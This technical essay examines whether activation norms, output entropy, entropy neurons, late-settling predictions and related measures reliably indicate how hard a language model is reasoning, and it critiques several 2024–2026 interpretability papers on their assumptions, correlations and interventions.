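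An unusually large norm on the first token raises the average for the whole text, and the effect is greater in shorter texts. Suppose the first token has a norm of 1,002 and every other token has a norm of 64. The average is 158 for a text of 10 tokens, 73 for 100 tokens and 65 for 1,000 tokens. An overseer who used this average to measure effort would conclude that the model works harder on shorter texts.

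This has affected at least one measurement. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) averaged each layer's hidden states over the tokens in a passage, then computed a single number for how similar the averages were across layers. Fifteen of 16 models fell below a theoretical reference value, and Gemma-3-12B was above it. When they left out the first token, or scaled every token's hidden state to the same length before averaging, Gemma fell below it too. The first token is easy to leave out, but full stops and line breaks are harder to deal with because they occur throughout a text and are more common in some kinds of writing than in others.

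Massive activations don't always dominate the norm. When McClendon and colleagues removed the largest entry from a token's hidden state, the norm changed by only about 5 per cent, because several other entries were also large. The small models they trained had a gradual range of large values, whereas in fully trained Pythia models a few values were far larger than the rest.

Extreme activation values are not always constant, either. Many recent models alternate standard attention with linear attention, a variant that needs less computation because it compresses earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 public models of this and similar kinds, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear. The extreme values peaked just before the standard attention layers. Their locations were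 stable, but their size varied between prose, scientific writing, mathematics, code and multilingual text. In these models, a change in norm might only mean that the text has switched from prose to code.

The size of massive activations also depends on how a model was trained. Sun and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion parameters, changing one aspect of the design or training at a time. The table shows some results. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

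| Training set-up | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| No weight decay | 12,275 | 10.4 |
| Twice as much training text | 1,848 | 9.5 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 520 | 9.8 |
| Extra normalisation, with input normalisation only for parts of attention | 92 | 10.0 |

Weight decay, a routine part of training, pulls weights towards zero. Without it, the largest activation more than tripled and the model became slightly worse. The last model in the table predicted text about as well as the standard one, although its largest activation was about a fortieth as large.

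Massive activations can still be useful to the network. An attention head's weights have to sum to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant. In that case, many heads put the weight on the first token, and its massive activations help make it a stable target. When Su and colleagues deleted the four largest values at the input to each standard attention layer in six models, average accuracy fell by between 22 and 64 per cent. But heads have to put unused attention somewhere whether a problem is easy or hard.

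### What normalisation removes

Leaving out some learned weights, the usual formula for the rescaling before each block is

normalised h = √d × h / ‖h‖

where d is the number of entries. Multiplying the whole hidden state by a constant leaves the result, and so the block's update, almost unchanged. What matters is the size of each component relative to the others.

This also applies to the entries within a hidden state. In the earlier example, normalisation turns the entry of 1,000 into about 63.9 and each entry of 1 into about 0.064, so the next block receives almost the same vector whatever the ordinary entries contain. Sun and colleagues found this in Llama 2 7B. Tokens with massive activations had varied hidden states before the extreme values appeared, but afterwards their hidden states pointed in nearly the same direction. For these tokens, a very large norm means later blocks receive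 less of what distinguishes them from other tokens.

The network doesn't seem to need this arrangement to predict text well. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed normalisation from trained GPT-2 models. They changed one normalisation layer at a time, dividing by a fixed average instead of each token's own spread of values, and trained the model a little more after each change. In ordinary GPT-2 Medium, the first token's norm jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in the third layer. In the version without normalisation, it stayed between about 300 and 500 in all layers. The extra training included a penalty that encouraged tokens to have similar norms, but the same change occurred without the penalty. On web text like that used for the extra training, this model predicted almost as well as one that had the same training but kept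 its normalisation.

### Entropy neurons

The model normalises its hidden state one last time just before computing the logits, so the state's norm directly affects the output. A longer hidden state is divided by a larger number. If the extra length is in directions that don't contribute directly to the logits, the division shrinks the differences between logits and makes the probabilities more even. Output entropy then rises even though no token gained or lost support relative to the others before the division.

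In 2024, Wes Gurnee and colleagues found that raising the activity of certain neurons in language models changed output entropy more than raising the activity of others, and named them entropy neurons. A neuron here is one unit inside a feed-forward network, and it adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, multiplied by how active the neuron is. Entropy neurons sit in the last layer and have large output weights, yet have little direct effect on the logits.

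*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explained how entropy neurons work. The matrix that converts the hidden state into logits almost ignores certain directions, about a dozen out of 768 in GPT-2 Small, and entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions. To test whether entropy neurons act through normalisation, Stolfo and colleagues set one neuron at a time to its average activity and measured the change in the model's prediction error, first normally and then with the final normalisation's divisor held fixed. Fixing the divisor removed a substantial part of the effect for six entropy neurons, and in some cases most of it, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. The researchers found entropy neurons in models from five families, up to Llama 2 7B.

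They also gave GPT-2 Small sequences of 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again. The second half is very easy to predict, since the model only has to copy, and its output entropy fell sharply. But one entropy neuron, which lengthens the hidden state, became more active during the copying. When the researchers capped it at its average activity from the first half, entropy fell by up to a further 70 per cent. The neuron seems to act as a hedge, making correct predictions slightly less confident but limiting the damage when a confident prediction is wrong.

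Stolfo and colleagues found other neurons that can raise entropy without relying on the norm. These neurons push the model's predictions towards each token's overall frequency. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, raising the activity of one such neuron moved the predictions closer to these frequencies and increased entropy. Researchers use output entropy to measure uncertainty because it can be high when several continuations are plausible, but it can therefore also be high because the network has made its predictions more cautious in general.

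If entropy neurons work by changing the divisor, they should have no effect in models without normalisation, where the divisor is fixed. Baroni and colleagues identified the same three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium before and after removing normalisation. Setting each one to its average activity made the original model's predictions worse but had no effect on the model without normalisation.

The model without normalisation was also overconfident, and its average output entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Baroni and colleagues suspect that causes other than the loss of the entropy neurons contributed. The extra training may be one of them, since entropy neurons also became less important in a comparison model that had the same amount of extra training but kept its normalisation.

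### Same norm, different entropy

An example shows how the norm and output entropy can move together, in opposite directions or separately. Suppose a hidden state has two perpendicular parts, each of length 1, and the output layer maps the first to logits and the second to zero. The state's norm is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. For simplicity, assume normalisation divides by the norm and omits the factor √d. The first part then has length 1/1.41, or about 0.71.

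Let the model choose between three tokens, whose logits are the normalised length of the readable part times 6, 3 and 0. The logits are about 4.24, 2.12 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.88, 0.11 and 0.01. The entropy is 0.40 nats. (A nat is the unit of entropy with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.)

If we lengthen only the readable part, to √3, the norm rises to √(3 + 1) = 2 and the normalised readable part grows to √3/2, or about 0.87. The logits move further apart and the entropy falls to 0.28 nats. If we instead lengthen only the ignored part to √3, the norm again rises to 2, but the normalised readable part shrinks to 0.5. The logits become 3, 1.5 and 0, and the entropy rises to 0.62 nats. An entropy neuron makes this second kind of change. Lengthening both parts to √2 also gives a norm of 2, but it only multiplies the whole state by a constant, so the entropy stays the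 same.

| Hidden state | Norm | Normalised readable part | Probability of top token | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Longer readable part | 2 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| Both parts longer | 2 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Longer ignored part | 2 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.62 |

The three tokens rank in the same order in every row, because the logits are always 6, 3 and 0 times a positive number, so a system that always picked the most probable token would write the same word each time. An overseer who saw only that the norm had risen from 1.41 to 2 could not tell whether the model had become more confident, less confident or neither.

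Entropy can also change while the norm stays the same. If the readable part shrinks to 0.71 and the ignored part grows to 1.22, the norm is still 1.41, but the normalised readable part is 0.5 and the entropy is again 0.62 nats. This change would not trigger an alarm on the norm. It would trigger one on entropy, even though the model still ranked the tokens in the same order.

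## Do larger activation norms mean harder reasoning?

*The Tell-Tale Norm* makes the fullest case that the norm measures effort. In a lay summary of the paper, Zhang and colleagues write that the norm reveals "exactly where and how hard" a model is thinking, and they compare it to a brain using more energy on a difficult task. They support this with a theorem, correlations, an experiment that shrinks high-norm states, and three ways of using the norm to improve a model's answers. The theorem and the main correlations depend on "reasoning features", which they found with sparse autoencoders.

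### How to find a "reasoning feature"

A single entry of a hidden state usually responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the hidden state as a combination of features. It has many more features than the hidden state has entries, but only a few are active at once. Its encoder computes an activation for every feature:

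z = ReLU(Wh + b)

W and b are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the hidden state by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its activation, so that ĥ = Σ zᵢdᵢ. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises activity, which pushes most activations to zero. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two terms. If only features 5 and 90 are active, with activations of 3 and 4, the hidden state is roughly 3d₅ + 4d₉₀.

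Zhang and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each layer, using hidden states from models answering MMLU-Pro, a test of many academic subjects. For each question, the model wrote one answer with explicit reasoning and tried to give another directly. They averaged each feature's activation over the tokens of each answer and compared the averages. They used the term "reasoning features" for those with the largest increases in the answers with explicit reasoning.

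Both answers are to the same question, so the topic can't explain the difference. But thinking answers contain different words, such as "wait" and "therefore", so a feature that merely detects "wait" would pass this test.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined how common such features are. They selected features by a similar contrast, between worked reasoning and ordinary web text, and took the top 100 in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each feature into text without reasoning, which raised the activation of 45 to 90 per cent of the features. For 248 of the others, they had a language model write non-reasoning text that activated the feature, and paraphrase reasoning text so that it no longer activated the feature. They judged none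 of the 248 to be a genuine reasoning feature.

This is a strict standard, and reasoning might be spread over many features even if no single one tracks it. But the concern clearly applies to Zhang and colleagues' features. At layer 30 of Qwen3-8B, the tokens that most activated them included "but", "so", "thus" and "if". Zhang and colleagues see these words as signs that the model is controlling its reasoning. However, the words would probably be more common in any written-out argument than in other text, even if the argument was easy to produce.

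### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem connects the rise in the norm to the rise in the reasoning features. Let Δ be the squared norm of the thinking answer's average hidden state minus the squared norm of the direct answer's average hidden state. Then

c₁√(Δ − ε) ≤ Σ Δzᵢ ≤ c₂√(Δ + ε)

Here Δzᵢ is the increase in the average activation of reasoning feature i, ε collects the approximation errors, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The proof needs four assumptions:

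1. The features' directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, approximately.
2. The autoencoder reconstructs hidden states accurately.
3. The direct answer's average state is a "base", and the thinking answer's average state is the same base plus a reasoning part at nearly right angles to it.
4. The autoencoder represents the base and the reasoning part with separate features.

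The third assumption does much of the work. If the base b and the reasoning part r are at right angles, Pythagoras's theorem gives

‖b + r‖² = ‖b‖² + ‖r‖²

so Δ is simply ‖r‖², and the norm has to rise. This step has nothing to do with reasoning. If a model answered in rhyme, and rhyming added something at right angles to the base, the same proof would show that the norm measures rhyming.

Zhang and colleagues measured the angle between the base and the reasoning part. Averaged over the last quarter of the layers, the angle was about 87 degrees, the base had a length of about 186, and the reasoning part had a length of about 117. These figures imply that the thinking answer's average state had a norm of about 225. If the angle had been 108 degrees, a reasoning part of the same length would not have raised the norm. At layer 5, the angle was smaller, at about 72 degrees.

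In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues describe all four assumptions as verified. But the angle shows only that the difference between thinking and direct answers is nearly perpendicular to what they share, not that this difference is reasoning. The check on the fourth assumption is partly circular. Together, 668 reasoning features closely reproduced the direction of r (cosine similarity 0.95), but the researchers had chosen reasoning features because they differed between the two kinds of answer, and r is that difference.

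Even if all four assumptions hold, the norm may be a poor measure of how active the features are. One feature with an activation of 10 produces a reasoning part of length 10. So do 100 perpendicular features with an activation of 1 each, which add up to 100. With 668 features, the total activation could be anywhere from 1 to about 26 times the length of r. The theorem gives a tighter upper limit, based on the few features active on any one token, but an average over a whole answer can include many more features.

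The theorem also concerns the norm of an average state, not the average norm of the tokens. Suppose a direct answer has two tokens with hidden states (3, 4) and (3, −4), and a thinking answer has two tokens that both have the state (5, 0). Every token has a norm of 5, so the tokens' norms don't distinguish the two answers. But the average states are (3, 0) and (5, 0), so Δ is 25 − 9 = 16. The theorem therefore gives little support to the experiments, which mostly use the norms of individual tokens.

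### Layers or tokens?

Zhang and colleagues report the following Spearman correlations, which compare how two quantities rank the same items.

| Model | Norm and reasoning features | Norm and final output entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.84 | 0.52 |

According to the paper's appendix, the rank correlations in the first column compare each layer's norm with the activation of the reasoning features in the same layer, across all layers. They therefore show that layers with larger norms tend to have more active reasoning features. They don't show that tokens or problems with larger norms do too.

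Two quantities that both rise with depth will correlate even if they are otherwise unrelated, as shoe size and vocabulary do in children. The norm generally rises with depth, and at least part of that growth is built into the weights. If it rose at every layer, layer number would correlate with the reasoning features exactly as well, because Spearman correlations use only rank order. Zhang and colleagues compared the norm with three kinds of entropy rather than with layer number. The entropy of each layer's provisional prediction correlated with the features at about −0.6 to −0.7, as expected if predictions become more certain with depth.

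The growth in late layers is also a doubtful sign of extra computation. In the models that *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* examined, later layers made smaller updates relative to the hidden state. Updates were nearly at right angles to the hidden state in the middle layers, but in later layers they pointed increasingly along it and so changed its direction less.

The appendix is less clear about output entropy. Each token has only one final output entropy, so the second column presumably compares tokens, using norms from the last quarter of the layers. If so, this result is better evidence, because depth can't explain it. But entropy neurons can raise both the norm and the entropy without harder reasoning.

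The positive correlation also fits badly with Zhang and colleagues' explanation of why norms grow. They suggest that critical tokens need sharper differences between logits, which require a larger norm. But sharper differences mean lower entropy. They take the idea from research on image classifiers, in which familiar images tend to have larger norms than unfamiliar ones. If language models behaved the same way, easy problems might well have the larger norms. Zhang and colleagues add that hard-to-predict tokens receive the strongest corrections in training, which could enlarge their norms. If so, a large norm might reflect how hard a token was to learn rather than how hard the model is working now.

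Comparing norms within one layer avoids the problem of depth. At layer 34 of Qwen3-8B, the norm was consistently higher in thinking answers than in direct ones. This is probably the best correlational evidence in the paper, although the answers differ in wording as well as reasoning.

### Shrinking the high-norm states

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models depend on their high-norm states. In the last quarter of the layers, they multiplied the hidden states of some tokens by 0.1, choosing either tokens whose norms exceeded a threshold or the same proportion of tokens at random. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, when they did this to 1 per cent of tokens in each of these layers. GPQA consists of difficult science questions and GSM8K of school maths problems.

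| Model and test | Unchanged | High-norm tokens shrunk | Random tokens shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 54.69 | 11.83 | 41.83 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 95.91 | 83.78 | 89.52 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GPQA | 50.45 | 47.55 | 48.64 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GSM8K | 88.34 | 84.88 | 86.11 |

Shrinking high-norm states did more harm in all four cases, though the difference was small for the Llama model. This shows that those states matter, but not that the model was working harder when it produced them. Similarly, deleting the verbs from a contract does more damage than deleting random words, even if the verbs weren't the hardest part to write.

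The damage doesn't seem specific to reasoning either. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. Qwen3-8B's score of 11.83 suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. Zhang and colleagues' own example also suggests broader damage. They gave a model a simple problem about three friends sharing money. When they shrank 271 of 2,048 tokens at random, the model's text was full of stray characters and foreign words, but it still reached the right answer of $120. When they shrank 91 high-norm tokens, the model turned one of the friends into Cinderella and ended by repeating dollar signs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the high-norm tokens were pivotal to the reasoning, but it seems at least as likely that the model had lost the ability to write coherent text.

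Because of normalisation, the next layer receives almost the same vector as before, but everything that later layers add now counts ten times as much relative to the token's existing state. The intervention therefore mostly tests what happens when later updates outweigh that state.

Some high-norm states matter for reasons unrelated to problem difficulty. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found that when researchers prevented massive activations on the first token, attention heads stopped putting unneeded attention there. If the high-norm group included tokens with massive activations, shrinking it could have badly damaged the model without affecting anything that varies with effort.

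A more informative control would match the random tokens to the high-norm ones by word and position. Researchers could also test whether shrinking high-norm states reduces performance less when the model only has to copy a text. If performance fell just as much on copying, the states would be important for writing in general.

### Using the norm to improve answers

Zhang and colleagues use the norm in three methods for improving answers. The first runs a layer again when a token's norm peaks there. The second steers the model by adding a high-norm state from earlier in the same answer. The third has the model write several answers and selects one using a score based on their norms. On average, the methods raised accuracy by a relative 4.51 per cent, and by 9.13 per cent on the hardest tests. Rerunning layers raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems,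 from 60.00 to 70.00 per cent, equivalent to solving three more problems.

To find peaks, Zhang and colleagues compare each norm with the others in the same answer:

threshold = Q₃ + 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁)

A quarter of the tokens have norms below Q₁, and three quarters have norms below Q₃. If Q₁ is 100 and Q₃ is 120, the threshold is 150, and it doubles to 300 if they are 200 and 240.

When the researchers replaced this with a fixed threshold, the average norm on MMLU-Pro, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 70.00 to 23.33 per cent, far worse than without the method. They conclude that no universal threshold works, because a norm that is high for school maths may be low for GPQA. But their fixed threshold was also low, because it was an average rather than a level that only outliers exceed. Lowering the adaptive threshold, by replacing 1.5 with 0.5, cut accuracy to 36.67 per cent. So some of the drop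 with the fixed threshold probably came from rerunning layers too often, and a higher fixed threshold might have done better.

The adaptive threshold identifies only tokens that stand out from the rest of the answer, so it might miss the effort of a model that worked equally hard throughout a difficult proof.

Steering and selection worked worse together than separately. On AIME 2024, each raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 60.00 to 66.67 per cent, but the combination left it at 60.00. On AIME 2025, the combination scored 50.00 per cent, below the 56.67 per cent the model scored without either method. Zhang and colleagues suggest that steering changes the norms on which selection relies. This explanation is plausible. Adding a long vector to a hidden state can increase its norm without improving the reasoning, so a deliberately raised norm is no longer good evidence about the answer.

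The methods also made models worse at recalling facts. On NQ-Open, which asks short factual questions, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 28.80 per cent to 25.18 with rerunning, 25.24 with steering and 26.78 with selection. Zhang and colleagues think the model may have tried to work out facts that it should have retrieved. They think the norm still reflects the intensity of computation on such questions, but that more intensity doesn't help.

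### Length, subject and difficulty

Answers to the harder AIME and GPQA questions had total norms two to three times as large as answers to school maths problems. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the length of the answers. If every token has a norm of 200, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a total of 200,000 and one of 3,000 tokens has a total of 600,000, so the total reflects only the number of tokens.

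They also calculated the ratio between the norms in the last and first layers they examined, which depends less on length. It was highest for AIME and GPQA and lowest for the two sets of school maths problems. This makes the ratio a more promising measure of difficulty, but they compared only six tests, which also differ in subject and format.

Peaks in the norm depended more on the subject. They were rarer but larger on maths than on questions that required broad knowledge. GPQA resembled AIME in its total norm but the knowledge tests in its peaks. Someone who counted peaks to measure effort might therefore conclude that a model worked harder on general knowledge than on competition maths. Zhang and colleagues accept that the norm is not a one-dimensional measure of reasoning and probably reflects a mixture of factors.

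Length can be hard to remove from a measure because it affects so many other things. Counting words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" seemed to predict whether Qwen3-8B's maths answers were correct, with an AUC of 0.807. When *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) corrected for answer length, the AUC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing.

Correcting for length can even reverse a result. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, followed hidden states from token to token as models solved problems in programming, maths and logic. They measured the directness of each path by dividing the distance between its ends by the total distance travelled. Longer paths are usually less direct. With random steps of equal length, for example, the ratio is about 0.10 after 100 steps and 0.05 after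 400. Harder problems at first seemed to produce less direct paths, but they produced more direct ones once the researchers removed the effect of length. In programming, the median correlation between difficulty and corrected directness was 0.41 for models trained to reason, but −0.04 for similar models without that training. This difference was weaker in maths and nearly absent in logic. Directness therefore does seem to be related to difficulty after the correction, at least in programming, but this is evidence about the path of the hidden states rather than their norms.

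Comparing different problems can also mislead. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), after the model had written only four tokens, a probe of its hidden states predicted whether the attempt would succeed with an AUC of 0.849. When researchers compared attempts at the same problem, a probe did no better than guessing (AUC 0.490). The first result came mostly from detecting which problems were easy.

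The selection method tests the norm more fairly in this respect because it chooses between answers to the same question. Its gains suggest that the norm contains some information about answer quality, though one version of the score adds up norms and so favours longer answers. Two related measures did less well in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*. They were based on the norm of the change in the hidden state, one between layers and the other between tokens, and their AUCs for distinguishing correct from incorrect answers ranged from 0.45 to 0.69.

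### Difficulty at the same norm

There is some direct evidence that the norm can fall at an earlier layer on harder questions. *ObfusQAte* (2025) compared ordinary factual questions with versions that obscured what they were asking. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the average norm dropped sharply at around layer 14 for the ordinary questions, but at around layer 12 for the obscured ones. *ObfusQAte* interprets the earlier drop as the model compressing the meaning too early. The obscured questions also differ in vocabulary and probably in length, so the result isn't conclusive, but it doesn't fit a simple rule that harder problems produce larger norms.

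Other researchers have found signs of difficulty in properties that the norm doesn't measure. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) measured how many dimensions a model's hidden states occupied during an answer. This number separated the easiest from the hardest problems in a maths test with AUCs of 0.90 to 0.96. But harder problems tend to produce longer answers, and a longer answer gives the hidden states more opportunity to spread into new dimensions.

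Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, avoided the effect of answer length by measuring the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. They calculated how much of the squared norm came from the largest 10 per cent of entries. Multiplying the hidden state by a constant doesn't change this share, and two hidden states with the same norm can have different shares. For example, (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have a norm of 5, but the largest entry supplies 64 per cent of the squared norm in the first and all of it in the second.

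The share rose with difficulty. In one test, Jin and colleagues made multiple-choice questions harder by adding 5 or 10 plausible wrong answers to the original 10 options, without changing the question. The share rose each time, in nearly all of the 14 subjects. Prompt length may explain part of the result, because the extra options made the prompts longer and the share rose with prompt length in another of their experiments. The pattern was clear on average but noisy for individual questions.

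## Do output entropy, late-settling predictions and reasoning length measure effort?

Output entropy is in some ways easier to interpret than the norm, because it has a unit and an overseer doesn't have to choose a layer. But the entropy of the next-token distribution can be high for several reasons, most of which have little to do with effort.

### Ignorance, wording and forks

A model's output entropy can be the same for different reasons. Suppose the model gives three next tokens a probability of one third each, so the entropy is 1.58 bits. If it is completing "The treaty was signed in", it may not have learned the date. If it is completing "The weather was", the tokens might be "lovely", "beautiful" and "glorious", any of which would do. In the middle of a proof, the tokens might begin three different strategies, and the choice could determine whether the proof succeeds. Entropy neurons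 can also raise output entropy without changing how the model ranks the tokens.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2024 to remove the effect of wording. They ask a model the same question several times, use a language model to group answers with the same meaning, and calculate the entropy over the groups. Suppose they ask for the capital of Australia ten times, and the model answers "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" three times, "The capital is Canberra" twice and "Sydney" once. If each wording counts as a separate answer, the entropy is 1.85 bits. Grouping the first three wordings gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a semantic entropy of 0.47 bits. If the four answers had named four different cities, the semantic entropy would have been 1.85 bits.

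Semantic entropy is well suited to detecting made-up answers, which was Farquhar and colleagues' aim, though it can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. It is much less suited to measuring effort, because it is zero both for a model that recalls "Canberra" at once and for one that always reaches the right answer after a long proof. Grouping answers by meaning also hides differences in reasoning, because two proofs that use different strategies but reach the same answer go into the same group.

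Reasoning models usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the model's answers and training makes the choices that led to correct ones more likely. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) compares ordinary training of this kind with training on only the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy, which it calls forking tokens. From experiments on Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, it concludes that these tokens account for most of the gains in reasoning. In the two larger models, training on the remaining tokens may even have done harm.

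This is good evidence that high-entropy tokens matter for learning, but a model may not be working harder when it produces them. When training makes a chosen token more likely, the gradient on that token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave it. This factor is 0.5 if p is 0.5, but only 0.01 if p is 0.99. A model therefore has little to learn from tokens it was already almost certain to choose, regardless of how much computation they took.

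Reinforcement learning also often lowers entropy, because it makes rewarded choices more probable. Suppose a model at first chooses each of two good ways to start a problem half the time, and after training chooses one of them 90 per cent of the time. Its entropy at that token falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, although the problem and the amount of arithmetic are the same. An overseer who compared the two versions might conclude that the newer one was making less effort.

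Even whether accuracy rises or falls with entropy depends on the model. In tests by Chen and colleagues, lower entropy usually went with more accurate answers, but Qwen3-30B-Thinking was more accurate when its entropy was higher on two of the four benchmarks, both maths competitions. On those two, its correlations between low entropy and accuracy were −0.68 and −0.80.

### Counting late-settling predictions

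Chen and colleagues' own measure is the deep-thinking ratio, which is the share of tokens whose predictions form late in the network. They compute it as follows:

1. Use the final matrix to get a provisional prediction from every layer.
2. Measure how far each provisional prediction p is from the final prediction q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, D = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q), where H is entropy. With base-2 logarithms, D is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if they have no tokens in common.
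3. Find the settling layer, which is the first layer where D is 0.5 or less.
4. Count the tokens that settle in roughly the last 15 per cent of layers, and divide by the number of tokens in the answer.

OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B has 36 layers, so a token counts as late-settling if it settles in layer 31 or later. If 150 of an answer's 1,000 tokens settle that late, the ratio is 0.15.

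A token can "settle" at a layer that gives it a probability of only about 0.3, because that is enough for D to fall below 0.5 if the final layer gives it a probability of 1. The prediction can also move away again afterwards. If the divergences in a ten-layer model are 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, the token settles at layer 3, where D first falls below 0.5, even though the prediction keeps changing until the end. A token therefore doesn't count as deep-thinking if the model gives the right token a high probability early, shifts towards another token and then comes back, although this is probably the closest thing to reconsidering that can happen while a transformer computes a single token.

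To test the ratio, Chen and colleagues had eight model variants write 25 answers to each question in four benchmarks (three maths competitions and the science test GPQA). For each of the 32 combinations of variant and benchmark, they sorted the answers by ratio into five equal groups, calculated each group's accuracy, and correlated accuracy with the ratio across the groups. They did the same for other measures.

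| Measure | Average correlation with accuracy | Combinations with the opposite sign | Most extreme opposite result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-thinking ratio | 0.687 | 2 of 32 | −0.657 |
| Negative entropy | 0.571 | 4 of 32 | −0.801 |
| Number of tokens | −0.594 | 3 of 32 | 0.871 |

The ratio had the highest average correlation of all the measures tested and the fewest reversals. But a correlation across five group averages can be much stronger than the relationship across individual answers, because averaging removes most of the variation. Suppose the groups' ratios were evenly spaced and their accuracies were 60, 61, 62, 63 and 64 per cent. The correlation would be 1, but an answer from the top group would be only 4 percentage points more likely to be right than one from the bottom group.

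The groups also seem to mix answers to different questions, so a high ratio might reflect an easy question rather than a good attempt, as with the probe in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*. That would count against the ratio as a measure of effort, because easy questions should need less effort. Accuracy is an odd test of such a measure anyway. Pupils widen more for 16 × 23 than for 7 × 8, and people get 16 × 23 wrong more often, but psychologists don't treat those errors as evidence against using pupil size to measure effort.

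### The ratio at different reasoning settings

A more direct test is to ask the model for more effort. Users of the GPT-OSS models can set their reasoning level to low, medium or high. Chen and colleagues found that at higher settings, GPT-OSS-120B was more accurate on a maths competition and on GPQA, but its deep-thinking ratio was lower.

They suggest that the higher settings spread the computation over more tokens, so each token needs less revision, and they warn that the ratio may not be comparable between models or settings. This explanation is reasonable, but a longer answer has a lower ratio only if the extra tokens settle late less often than the others. This may happen because many of them repeat earlier phrases or carry out routine steps.

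Chen and colleagues also show two answers by this model to the same geometry problem. The wrong one has 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9 per cent, which makes about 3,850 late-settling tokens. The right one has 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0 per cent, which makes about 710. The model thought harder about the right answer if effort is measured by the ratio, but more than five times as hard about the wrong one if it is measured by the total.

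The results also depend on how one measures the distance between predictions. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, the correlation with accuracy was 0.869 using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but −0.698 using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Chen and colleagues think this may be because the Kullback–Leibler divergence is asymmetric and numerically unstable. They may be right, but a researcher could not have worked out which formula to use just from the idea that predictions that settle late take more effort.

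The ratio is more convincing for choosing between answers to the same question, because differences in difficulty can't affect the result. Chen and colleagues generated 48 answers to each question, kept the half with the highest ratios and took a majority vote. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B scored 94.7 per cent this way, against 92.7 per cent with a majority vote over all 48, and used about half as many tokens. On GPQA, however, choosing answers by a measure of the model's confidence worked slightly better than choosing them by the ratio.

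They calculated the ratio from only the first 50 tokens of each answer, and using 2,000 tokens was no better. In their geometry example, the model spends its first 50 tokens restating the problem. The ratio seems to detect something useful about an answer, but it can do so before the model has done most of its reasoning.

### HyperLens and the refinement area

Decoding an early layer with the final matrix is a rough method, since training doesn't require early hidden states to be readable that way. *HyperLens* (Lu, Fan and Xu, 2026) found that in Qwen2.5-7B this method produced meaningful words only at the last layer. A prediction may therefore seem to settle late because the decoder doesn't work on earlier layers.

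HyperLens gets around this by using the model's own last layers as part of the decoder. In a model with 28 layers, for example, it can take the hidden state after layer 10, pass it straight through layers 24 to 28 and then apply the final matrix. Lu and colleagues call the number of borrowed layers the focal depth. At each layer, they record the model's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its leading candidates, averaged over the answer's tokens. They then add up how far confidence falls short of certainty:

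Ω = Σ (1 − C(k))

C(k) is the confidence at layer k, and the sum starts at the layer where confidence begins to climb. Ω is called the refinement area. If confidence at the last four layers is 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the refinement area is 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.6.

At a focal depth of five, Qwen2.5-7B had a refinement area of 1.78 on easy coding tasks and 3.05 on hard ones. With the simple decoder, the confidence curves for easy and hard tasks were indistinguishable. Across eight models and four subjects, the refinement area was larger for hard tasks in almost every case, though the gap was small for logic and general knowledge.

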